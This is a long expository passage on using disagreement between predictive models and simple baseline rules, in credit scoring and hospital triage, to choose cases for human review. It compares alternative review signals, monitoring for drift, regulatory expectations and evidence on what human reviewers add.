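### A credit score against a model, for a million households

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) made a comparison that a lender would need before using disagreement to trigger human review. Using the credit files of one million American households from the bureau Experian, they compared a widely used credit score with their own model, which combines a deep neural network with gradient boosting. The model used 79 facts from those files and left out anything the law forbids in a score. Both the score and the model were meant to predict whether a borrower would be at least 90 days late on any debt within two years. Albanesi and Vamossy trained the model on one quarter's files, tested it on files from two years later, and repeated this for predictions from 2006 to 2016.

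The model had an average AUC of about 91%, compared with 85% for the credit score. It gave more weight to amounts owed (49%, compared with 30% in the score). It gave the length of the credit history, new credit and the credit mix about half the weight they have in the score.

Albanesi and Vamossy are often quoted for their finding that credit scores misclassify 41% of consumers. They sorted people by credit score into the industry's five bands, from deep subprime (below 500) to superprime (above 780). They then ranked the same people by the model's predicted risk and divided that ranking into five bands of the same sizes as the credit score bands. They counted a person as misclassified if the two bands differed. The table's default rates for "riskier" and "safer" are averages calculated from their more detailed results.

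| Credit-score band | Share of people | In a different band under the model | Defaulted, if the model's band was riskier | Defaulted, if the same | Defaulted, if safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 6.0% | 54.9% | – | 94.8% | 46.4% |
| Subprime | 20.1% | 47.3% | 92.5% | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Near prime | 14.0% | 69.7% | 37.1% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| Prime | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
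| Superprime | 23.6% | 25.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% | – |

Weighting each band's disagreement rate by the band's share gives a total of 40.8%, which matches the published 41%. That figure therefore measures how often the model and the credit score put people in different bands, not how many people's behaviour proved the score wrong. Two equally good models would also put many people in different bands, and this method would count each of them as misclassified. The near-prime band has the highest disagreement rate partly because it is narrow and has a neighbouring band on each side.

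The default rates are much better evidence that the model was usually more accurate than the credit score. Near-prime borrowers whom the model rated as riskier defaulted more than five times as often as those it rated as safer, although their credit scores put them all in the same band.

### What the lender would have to review

If a lender had a person review every application that the credit score and the model placed in different bands, four in ten applications would need a review. The real share would probably be higher, because people with low scores apply for credit more often. Weighting the bands by how often their members applied for a credit card raises the share to about 44%, assuming that applicants are typical of their band.

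The lender can greatly reduce this by choosing a different tolerance. The table assumes 10,000 applicants with the same mix of scores as the population and 15 minutes per review.

| What counts as a departure | Flagged, of 10,000 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in band | 4,080 | 1,020 |
| A difference of two bands or more | 490 | 120 |
| Opposite decisions, if the lender approves prime and superprime only | 1,280 | 320 |

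Nearly nine in ten of the differences are between neighbouring bands, and many of those would not change the decision. The published figures also show what happened to the people for whom the two decisions would have differed.

| Decision | People, of 10,000 | Default rate implied by the score's bands | Model's prediction | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 5,352 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
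| Model approves, score refuses | 638 | 30.3% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Model refuses, score approves | 638 | 6.0% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Both refuse | 3,372 | 41.7% | 45.8% | 46.1% |

Following the model in both disputed groups would have replaced 638 borrowers who defaulted at a rate of 17.2% with 638 who defaulted at a rate of 7.4%, avoiding about 63 defaults. A reviewer who habitually sided with the credit score would lose that gain.

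Yet the disagreements carried some information about the model's errors. Where the model and the credit score agreed, the model's predictions were within about 0.3 percentage points of the actual default rate. Where the model was more lenient than the score, it underestimated defaults by 1.2 points, and where it was stricter, it overestimated them by 3.2 points. In both groups, the actual default rate was between the two systems' estimates and much closer to the model's.

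If a reviewer checked the 638 people whom the model approved but the credit score would have rejected, she would find 47 future defaulters, or 7.4%, compared with 3.0% in a random sample of the model's approvals. Those 47 are about a quarter of all the defaulters whom the model approved, and the score would have approved the rest too.

For the severe departures, the yield depends on what the lender counts as an error, which the lender, like the hospital, has to decide before it starts counting. The model would refuse 638 people although the score would approve them. Of these, 528 did not default, so the model was wrong about 83% of them if errors are judged by outcomes. But if one default costs more than about five good loans earn, the lender is right to refuse a group with a 17.2% default rate, and most of the 528 refusals were reasonable even though those people did not default.

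Which of the two the bank names as its official policy also affects how the arrangement looks to an examiner. If the credit score is the official policy but the bank follows the model's decisions, the 638 lenient departures are low-side overrides, 16% of everyone below the cut-off, and the severe ones are high-side overrides, 11% of everyone above it. If the model is the official policy, the same decisions involve no overrides.

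### Young, low-income and minority applicants

Some applicants would be reviewed more often than others. A near-prime applicant is 2.7 times as likely as a superprime one to land in a different band under the model than under the credit score. Young, low-income and minority borrowers rank lower on average under both systems, and the credit score also sorts people in these groups less accurately. The last two columns of the table show how far the average person moves up or down a ranking of 100 when the model replaces the score, calculated from Albanesi and Vamossy's regression results.

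| Group | AUC of the score | AUC of the model | Move in rank, no default | Move in rank, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | +2.8 | −1.8 |
| Living in mainly Black and Hispanic areas | 0.802 | 0.881 | +2.5 | −3.5 |

Albanesi and Vamossy say that low-income defaulters lose about 7 places. Their coefficients imply that 7 places is the gap between low-income people who default and those who don't, and that the defaulters' own places barely change.

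For low-income people who keep up with their payments, 6 places is worth more than 30 points of credit score. Many of the model's disagreements with the score about these people would therefore be lenient, and a lender worried about its own losses reviews lenient disagreements most. Its reviewers would then see many poorer applicants who are mostly good risks. Each applicant would wait longer for an answer and face a reviewer who might trust the familiar score. Review could therefore unintentionally cancel the model's benefit to them. A lender can check for this by recording flag rates, waiting times and final decisions for each group, as far as the law lets it hold such data.

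The direction is less certain for minority borrowers. The figures above use neighbourhood as a proxy for race. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, the model ranked Black and Hispanic people about one place lower, relative to others, than the score did. Albanesi and Vamossy also cite an earlier mortgage study in which moving to a more flexible model left Black and white Hispanic borrowers worse off relative to white and Asian ones. So a lender can't assume that its own model will favour the same groups as this one.

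Much of the disagreement arises because the credit score penalises a short credit history more than the model does. About 93% of people in the lowest income fifth have thin files, meaning a credit history shorter than ten years or fewer than three types of credit, compared with 39% of everyone else. A reviewer would find the same explanation hundreds of times, so fixing the rule would take less work than continuing to review these cases.

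### Using the disagreement to repair the rule

Gadzinski and Castello developed a procedure for such repairs and applied it to short-term loans in Britain. They begin with the best fast-and-frugal tree standard software can find, then train a set of neural networks on the same few facts the tree uses. Each network starts from different settings, so the spread of their outputs shows how uncertain the prediction is.

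The next step is to chart how the networks' predicted risk changes as one fact changes, or two together. A tree tests one fact at a time and can easily miss a combination. In a hypothetical case, the charts might show that a short time in a job hardly matters for people who have never defaulted. A person studies the charts and decides whether to reorder the tree's questions or add a branch, with at most one extra branch at each question so that the tree stays readable. Here, the new branch would check for past defaults before the tree refuses applicants with under five years in their job. Gadzinski and Castello report that their augmented trees are significantly more accurate than the originals.

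This procedure uses the disagreement between the tree and the networks to change the rule once, without reviewing individual applicants. The new rule no longer refuses the people the old one refused wrongly. For a lender that uses disagreement to trigger human review, this change would remove a whole class of false alarms.

Each repair copies something from the complex model into the baseline, so if the model learned the pattern from bad data, both will make the same mistake. The person choosing the branches should therefore look for a reason for each one that doesn't come from the model, such as an analyst's knowledge of why the pattern would hold. The method also can't supply a fact missing from the tree's inputs, because the networks have no other inputs.

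### The loans nobody made

A lender can't fully measure its trigger's yield from its own records, because it learns whether the reviewer was right about a flagged applicant only if she approves the loan. The approved applicants don't represent the refused ones, since the reviewer chose them for looking better. The lender's records would show approved loans that went bad but not refused applicants who would have repaid, which would make caution look better than it is.

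Waiting to see whether borrowers repay helps only with the approved loans. Even for those, according to the OCC, the quality of new borrowers normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, and by then the lender may have replaced the model.

Albanesi and Vamossy avoid most of this problem because they count late payments on any debt in a person's file. Someone refused by one lender usually has other debts, so a lender can buy later bureau records to see how the applicants it refused fared with other lenders. These records are a useful but imperfect substitute. A person may keep up with a small card and still have been unable to afford the loan she asked for, and the records show no outcome for people with no other credit.

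The industry usually handles this with reject inference, in which the modeller estimates how refused applicants would have performed. The simplest method assumes that they would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same score. But if an analyst refused them because of something outside the score, this assumption understates how often they would have defaulted. It also can't be used to judge the analyst, because it implies that her extra information had no predictive value.

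The lender could estimate directly how many refusals were mistaken by approving a small random share of them. If it approved one in twenty of the severe departures at random, each loan would represent twenty similar applicants in the estimate. At the 17.2% default rate in the table, the lender would need about 220 loans to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 38 of them would default. At 10,000 applications a month, it would take seven months to make the loans and up to two more years to see the results.

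The FDIC dismisses the idea of lending to people a bank would otherwise refuse just to improve a model, calling it too expensive and potentially harmful. That objection is strong for refusals in general, since 41% of the people the model would refuse went on to default, but weaker for the disputed refusals, where 17.2% did. Small loans would limit the damage, though a default also hurts the borrower, and a lender should leave out anyone who plainly can't afford the payments.

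A lottery among disputed cases still can't reveal errors that both systems share. In the earlier table, both systems refused 3,372 people, of whom 1,818 did not default. To learn about people like them, a lender would have to approve some applicants whom both systems refuse.

Differences between reviewers are a cheaper source of evidence. If software assigns flagged cases to reviewers at random, a lenient reviewer will approve some applicants whom a strict one would have refused. The performance of those extra loans shows roughly how applicants refused by the strict reviewer would have repaid, but it provides little evidence about applicants whom every reviewer refuses.

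### What supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lists benchmarking against other models as one way to assess whether a model is sound, and says this may be more practical than studying the theory behind the model. It also recommends that banks compare predictions with real outcomes and consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions, as a credit score and a machine-learning model do when they use the same credit file.

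SR 26-2 doesn't call for comparing the two systems on each application or sending disagreements to a person, and it sets no tolerance for differences between them. The FDIC's older manual is more explicit that a difference from a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. Under the manual, examiners should find out whether managers looked into the cause.

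The new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a neural network that predicts default but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision, although it says the bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for the language model. Its definition of a model also excludes simple deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. A bank could therefore run a hand-written decision tree beside a language model without the guidance covering either.

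The guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the 1997 bulletin that contained the instructions on counting overrides. According to the same document, the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

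European law has more rules on the role of people. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements must document when staff may override a rating, record who did so, and analyse how the overridden loans performed, including the results for each person responsible. The EU's AI Act of 2024, whose duties phase in over several years, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but the Act doesn't specify which cases that person should review.

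The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request human intervention when a lender has used automated processing to assess them. The applicant triggers this review, so it needs no baseline. But people who get the loan they asked for have little reason to request one, so reviews will mostly uncover wrongful refusals and miss loans the model should have refused.

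## Other ways to choose cases for review, and how to compare them

In the example of a thousand patients, reviewing the 190 departures finds 20 of the model's 50 errors, while reviewing 190 patients at random would find nine or ten. A hospital could use other signals to choose which 190 patients to review. Most of these signals need more data than a points score does, so the hospital would want to know whether they find more errors.

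### The model's own confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is already in the model's output. A classifier normally gives each possible answer a probability, and the hospital can review the cases where the most likely answer has the lowest probability. If the model gives a single risk and the hospital admits patients at 5% or above, the doubtful cases are those near 5%. The hospital would review the man of 58, at 6%, but not a patient at 45%. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes this as perhaps the simplest approach and compares more elaborate ones against it.

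Choosing the cases where the model is least confident works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *System Switch* (2026) tested this with fast game-playing models that could hand a decision to a slower reasoning model. For one of them, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher (interval 2 to 8) when it handed over its least confident 30% of decisions than when it handed over a random 30%. For the two most accurate of the models not trained on the task, choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random. Training another model on the task made its confidence much more informative, although its answers were no better. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its confidence is useful for choosing cases.

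This signal misses confident errors. If the model gives a risk of 0.3% to a man who is having a heart attack, his score is far from the cut-off, so his case is not flagged for review.

Checking whether a prediction stays the same when a model is retrained doesn't solve the problem either. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, trained three kinds of model 100 times each on American intensive-care records and added the predictions of an established severity score. The predictions were inconsistent for 22.5% of about 58,000 patients. For another 12%, at least nine in ten predictions were wrong. Most of these errors were predictions of death for patients who survived, partly because the cut-offs accepted many false alarms. But 546 of these patients, 9% of all those who died, had been predicted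 to survive.

### The trust score

The trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) is the tested method most similar to the disagreement trigger. It compares the model's prediction with what happened in similar past cases.

The method groups past cases by their true outcome. Within each group, it can discard a set share of the cases that lie furthest from their ten nearest neighbours, since these may be unusual cases or mistakes in the records. For a new case, it measures the distance to the nearest remaining case with the outcome the model predicts, and to the nearest one with any other outcome. The trust score is the second distance divided by the first.

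Suppose the model predicts a cardiac event for the 58-year-old man. The most similar past patient who had an event is 6 units away, and the most similar one who didn't is 2 units away. The trust score is 2/6, or 0.33, so his case would be among the first reviewed. If the model had predicted no event, his score would have been 3. The score measures how far the model departs from a baseline of predicting whatever happened to the most similar patient.

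Low trust scores picked out errors more reliably than low confidence did in tests on five small public datasets with three kinds of classifier. Jiang and colleagues also tried a ratio of distances that ignored the model's prediction and measured only how ambiguous the case was. It did worse than the trust score, which suggests that disagreement with the model provides information beyond the ambiguity of the case.

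The advantage shrank as the classifier improved, much as the HEART score's usefulness does in the thousand-patient example. On images, where distances mean less because each case consists of thousands of pixels, the trust score offered little or no gain over confidence. The result on the hardest image set was essentially negative.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a low trust score means the model's prediction probably differs from the best one anyone could make from the same facts. The score doesn't show when that best prediction is itself often wrong. Stenwig and colleagues found that misclassified patients resembled others with the same prediction more than others with the same outcome. Such patients would probably get high trust scores and no review.

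### A second strong model

A language model can check another's answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second model the question and the first model's answer, and record the probability it assigns to each word or word fragment of that answer. From the average logarithm of these probabilities they calculate the cross-model perplexity, which is high when the second model assigns the answer a low probability. In their example, the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns "1942" a low probability.

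They measured each signal by its AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, and it was better in 12 of 15 pairs. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75).

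Gorbett and Jana also had the second model answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched. Where the two models' accuracy differed by more than 5 points, this check did better than perplexity on every test, scoring 0.90 on school mathematics compared with 0.62 for perplexity. It takes more computing, but it compares decisions in the same way as the disagreement trigger.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a simple rule, because the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. Gorbett and Jana did not test the reverse, such as a points score checking a capable model, and they expect it to work less well. In one pair whose accuracy differed by one point, perplexity did worse than chance (0.42), while the model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. All seven models were also small, and the errors of today's leading models overlap heavily.

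### Predicting where a person would do better

None of these signals depends on who will review the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If low confidence triggered review, those cases would go to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide.

Learning to defer, the method of Madras and colleagues, trains a model both to make a prediction and to decide whether to pass the case to a person. Training minimises the total error, counting the model's error on cases it decides and the person's error on cases it passes on. Older methods instead add a fixed penalty for every case passed on. Madras and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent if the person is equally accurate on every case, which is rarely true of real reviewers.

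In their experiments, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate or fairer, but the people were simulated. Each was a separate classifier with one extra fact, and in one version the researchers flipped 30% of its answers for men or for younger people. To use this method, a hospital would need past cases with the facts, a doctor's independent decision and the true outcome, and it would have to collect more when its staff changed.

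### Letting the model decide when to ask

A language model can also choose for itself whether to act or call a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when it should. If the model knows its chance of being right, it should escalate whenever that chance is below

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold is 75%.

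DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films. Each model received a short summary of what a decision tree had found, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a FICO score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. From these choices, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to escalate even when it was almost certainly right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

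They then removed the summary and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. That estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Telling GPT-5-mini how serious an error would be and allowing it more reasoning raised its share of correct escalation choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning brought another model's share close to 100%, but mostly by teaching it to calculate with the accuracy given in the summary, a figure nobody can supply for each case in practice. Without the summary, its share fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy figures.

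*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports a similar weakness in longer tasks. AI agents solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice that something was missing and ask a person. Training improved one model's judgment of when to ask.

A model that can judge its own case well still has no information about the other cases waiting for review. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) argues that whether an agent should ask depends on how busy the person is and what other agents need from her. A hospital with capacity for 190 reviews would have to rank the model's requests centrally, and the system under review would still determine which cases its reviewers see.

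### When a disagreement isn't worth resolving

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, raise an objection that applies to every signal based on disagreement. They argue that the important thing is how much a person's answer would improve the final decision, and that the size of the gap between AI and human "is not what matters".

One study used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the task was to choose the few aspects on which to ask a person. In the study's simplest formula, the value of asking about an aspect is the variance in the human answer that the AI's scores can't predict, multiplied by the square of that answer's weight in the final score. Suppose the model rates every paper's clarity two points higher than people do. Asking a person about clarity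 adds nothing, because anyone who knows about the gap can subtract two points. But if the model gives nearly every paper the same score for evidence while people's scores vary widely, asking about evidence adds a lot, even if the average gap is small.

With two aspects per paper, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than their formula did. With two or three aspects, choosing at random gave an error 0.08 to 0.17 points higher than the formula, so targeting disagreement was hardly better than chance. These differences are substantial, given that the error fell only from about 0.70 with the AI's scores alone to just under 0.50 with a full set of human judgments. A language model derived the human judgments from old reviews, which probably makes the absolute errors look too small.

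The objection applies to a trigger based on the gap between two probabilities. Patient C had a gap of 23 points, but both systems would admit her, so resolving it would not change the decision. The 58-year-old man had a gap of only 3.4 points, but his admission depended on it.

It applies less to a trigger that compares yes-or-no decisions, because one of the two decisions must be wrong and a correct review shows which one. Tan and colleagues also chose questions within a case, while the trigger chooses between cases. Still, in the Houston ECG study, reviewing the disagreements found 18 errors and random review would have found 17, so disagreement about the decision can also be nearly useless as a trigger. The remedy is to record how often review improves the decision for each kind of departure, and to stop reviewing the kinds where it almost never does.

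### What a simple rule has that the others lack

The doctor can see which items earned points in the HEART score, but a low confidence or trust score only shows her that something may be wrong, not where to look. The trust score can at least show her the most similar past patients. A second language model can write an explanation, but Sharma's fraud-detection agent wrote coherent explanations even when it was wrong.

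A rule that experts wrote also needs no training data, so it works on the first day. The trust score and learned deferral depend on labelled cases, often the same ones that trained the model. The rule does not need the model's internal probabilities, which a supplier may not disclose.

A readable reason can make up for a lower catch rate if it helps the reviewer recognise the error. Suppose she recognises 90% of the errors among flagged cases when she can see the rule's reasoning, and 60% when she sees only a number. She would correct 18 of the 20 errors the rule flags, and a rival signal that gives only a number would have to flag 30 errors to match that. These percentages are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

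### A test with equal numbers of reviews

A signal that sends more patients to review will usually find more errors, so a fair comparison gives every signal the same number of reviews. The hospital runs all the signals on the same patients and stores each result before anyone knows the outcome. Doctors don't see the flags during the test, since a flag could change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome. Afterwards, the hospital takes the 190 most suspicious cases according to each signal and counts the model's errors among them.

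A comparison also needs a rule for ordering tied cases. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* compares methods in the same way and leaves tied cases in their original order. In a hospital that could favour whoever arrived first, so it is safer to break ties at random. A yes-or-no departure leaves all the flagged patients tied. If doctors have time for only 100 of the 190 flagged patients and pick them at random, they will find about 10 or 11 errors.

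Another signal has to find more than 20 to do better. The table shows roughly the AUC this requires, assuming that each signal's scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Signal | AUC for finding errors | Errors found in 190 reviews, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| A model's own uncertainty, MMLU average | 0.59 | 14 |
| The simple rule in the example | Equivalent to 0.68 | 20 |
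| Cross-model perplexity, MMLU average | 0.73 | 23 |

The two MMLU figures show that competing methods could match the rule in the example. But they come from small language models answering exam questions, so they don't show that a second model would beat the HEART score in a hospital.

One month of data won't show which method is better. Suppose another method finds 26 errors per 1,000 patients and the rule finds 20, with 10 found by both. The comparison then depends on the 16 errors that only the other method found and the 10 that only the rule found, and the difference between those counts could easily be luck. At these rates, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 3,000 patients, and detecting it reliably would take more.

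If finding the truth takes expert work, the hospital can have experts examine only the patients picked by exactly one signal. Patients picked by both signals or by neither don't affect which signal does better.

That shortcut doesn't reveal how many errors were missed by every signal. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) treats disagreements between two language-model setups as a measure of workload, and stresses that a case can't be closed just because the setups agree, since both may share an error or a gap in their sources. Only a random sample of unflagged cases can reveal the missed errors. With seven errors in a sample of 200, the best estimate is about 28 missed errors per 1,000 patients, but anything from 14 to 57 is plausible, so the rule could be catching anywhere from 26% to 59% of errors. Tan and colleagues likewise recommend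 full reviews of a random share of cases, which also provide new data for improving how cases are chosen for review.

### Combining signals

If departures and low confidence each pick exactly 190 patients and doctors can review only 190, combining the two lists gains nothing. Doctors would start with the patients on both lists and fill the remaining places from whichever list had more errors among its other patients, so they would end up reviewing exactly the patients on that list.

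Graded scores can find more errors. For each case, the hospital can measure the gap between model and rule in log-odds and how close the model's output is to the cut-off. It can then put both on a common scale, add them and review the 190 cases with the highest totals. If each signal alone would find 20 errors and the two carry unrelated information, the sum would find about 25, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. If the signals rise and fall together, the sum would still find 20. The hospital can use its log to set each signal's weight, but 50 errors are too few to fit more than two or three weights.

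It should also reserve some reviews for random cases. Moving 20 of the 190 reviews from departures to unflagged patients would catch about two fewer errors among the departures and slightly less than one additional error among the unflagged patients.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) combines models while also allowing for uncertainty. Nearly 30% of kidneys from deceased American donors never reach a patient, often because they are hard to place. The task is to decide which kidneys to offer outside the normal waiting-list order. Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each estimate the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Each estimate has a 99% confidence interval, and a model's vote counts only if the whole interval is above or below the two-thirds cut-off.

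Of 21,574 test kidneys, both models voted the same way on 79.4%, and only one voted on 14.2%. The study set aside the remaining 6.5%, where neither voted or the votes conflicted, for individual review, but used a more complex model in place of the reviewer.

A disagreement trigger could borrow this idea to avoid flagging trivial disagreements near a cut-off. For a HEART score of 3, Dobies's interval runs from 0.4% to 4.8%. The whole interval is below a 5% cut-off, though only narrowly, so the score would count as a recommendation to discharge. The interval spans the 1% limit in the American guidelines, so with that limit the score would not count as a recommendation either way, and the hospital would have to decide what to do with these patients.

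### When the departure rate changes

The trigger also gives the hospital a count to track over time. If 19% of patients are normally departures, a week with 200 patients should have about 38, and random variation would usually leave the count between 27 and 49. A count outside that range, or several weeks near its edge, suggests something has changed. Lenient and severe departures need separate counts, because a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

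Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to trigger an alarm. They compare a model with many slightly altered versions of itself. For each batch of familiar cases, they record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original. These rates form a reference range. During deployment, the alarm is triggered if a new batch's highest rate exceeds a high percentile of that range, such as the 95th.

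One test of the alarm used a model that predicts death within 14 days of hospital admission. The model was trained on records from before 2018 and stayed about as accurate in later years, and the alarm seldom sounded. Another model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52. When older patients were added to its test data, accuracy fell and the alarm detected the drop. The alarm was much less reliable with small batches. On a heart-disease dataset where the model was known to perform worse, batches of 50 patients set off the alarm 69% of the time on average, and the rate varied widely between runs.

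An alarm doesn't identify its cause. The patients may have changed, a supplier may have updated the model, or the laboratory may have introduced a troponin test with a different normal limit, which changes the rule's points. The hospital can narrow this down by rerunning the model and the rule on a fixed set of old cases. If the outputs of either one differ from those stored earlier, it has changed. If neither has changed, the hospital should look at its new patients and at how staff record their data.

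American bank supervisors asked for something similar in their 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 has replaced. In a passage quoted in slides from U.S. Bank, they called for investigating differences between a model and its benchmark and checking whether those differences are within an expected range.

A steady departure rate is only weak evidence that the model is as accurate as before. If the improved model in the thousand-patient example deteriorated into the original one, it would make five times as many errors, but the departure rate would barely change.

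The rate also stays the same if the facts about each case keep their usual pattern but their relation to the outcome changes. In a recession, applicants with the same income and payment history may default more often, while the scorecard and the model both give the same outputs as before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated several changes in a set of about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring without outcomes detected every change that affected the transactions' recorded features, but it missed the change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Only true outcomes can reveal such a change, so random sampling of unflagged cases has to continue after the test ends.

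## What human reviewers add to the flagged cases

In the example of a thousand patients, the trigger flags 190, and the model is right about 170 of them (89.5%). When the reviewer's verdict replaces the model's, review reduces errors only if she is right about more than 170.

Suppose the reviewer is right about 85% of the flagged patients. She then makes 28.5 mistakes on average where the model made 20. Nobody reviews the 30 errors that the rule and the model share, so those remain, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. If she were right about 95%, the total would fall to 39.5. She would have to be much more accurate to reduce the improved model's errors, because that model is already right about 192 of its 194 flagged patients, or 99%.

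A reviewing doctor's overall accuracy combines how many of the model's errors she corrects with how many of its correct decisions she wrongly reverses, so the two are worth recording separately. If the model is wrong in 20 of 190 flagged cases, a doctor who judges 90% of each kind correctly corrects 18 errors but introduces 17 by reversing correct decisions, so the hospital pays for 190 reviews that reduce the total number of errors by one.

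### When one mistake costs more than the other

An error count treats a missed heart attack and an unnecessary night in hospital as equally bad. Suppose the hospital considers a missed cardiac event as bad as ten unnecessary admissions. The table splits the 190 flagged patients by the direction of the departure. The reviewer's figures are invented.

| | Lenient: model discharges, rule admits | Severe: model admits, rule discharges |
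|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 170 | 20 |
| Model's errors | 12 missed events | 8 unnecessary admissions |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions she reverses | 30 | 1 |
| Accuracy, model alone | 93% | 60% |
| Accuracy after review | 81% | 90% |
| Cost in unnecessary admissions, model alone | 120 | 8 |
| Cost after review | 50 | 11 |

On the lenient departures, the reviewer is less accurate than the model but still reduces the weighted error total by more than half. On the severe departures, she is far more accurate than the model, but the one patient she wrongly sends home outweighs the seven admissions she avoids. A hospital with these priorities could let her overturn a discharge on suspicion but require firmer evidence to overturn an admission.

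If a missed event were as bad as 14 unnecessary admissions, admitting all 170 patients in the lenient group without review would do less harm than following the model. This would suggest that the model's cut-off for admission is too high.

### Knowing something the model doesn't

To improve on the model's prediction, a reviewer who has only the model's inputs would have to combine them better than the model does, and the hospital chose the model because it combines them well. She has a better chance if she knows something the model doesn't, as in Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the movies when the clinician knows he has just broken his leg.

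Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured how much more accurate people become when they have one fact that the AI lacks. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers with advice from a language model. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct answer, and knew that the AI didn't have it. Among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, final accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points between the two sets. Practice may explain some of that gain, because everyone did the rounds in the same order and had extra training in between.

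Real reviewers have to find such facts themselves. The best test of whether they do comes from trade credit, where suppliers let business customers pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company whose neural network recommends a credit limit for each customer. They randomly chose about half of 428 suppliers and gave them a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it.

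The improvement came from customers that were private firms with no social media accounts. A supplier may well know things about such a firm that aren't in any database. For listed companies and for private firms on social media, the slider made no detectable difference. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made payment worse, possibly because suppliers knowingly took more risk to win sales.

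Random assignment makes this strong evidence that discretion can help, but two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello and colleagues also did not register their subgroups in advance. The suppliers chose which credit limits to change, whereas a reviewer of flagged cases has to judge whatever the software sends her, including customers she knows nothing about.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed 24 loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender through 18,490 loans. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talked to the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the AI. However, the officer's changes reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

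The estimate probably overstates how much the officers added. It rests on the assumption that borrowers would have repaid equally well on the AI's terms. The difference in profit came mainly from officers lending more than the AI recommended, at a lender that nearly always recovers its money eventually.

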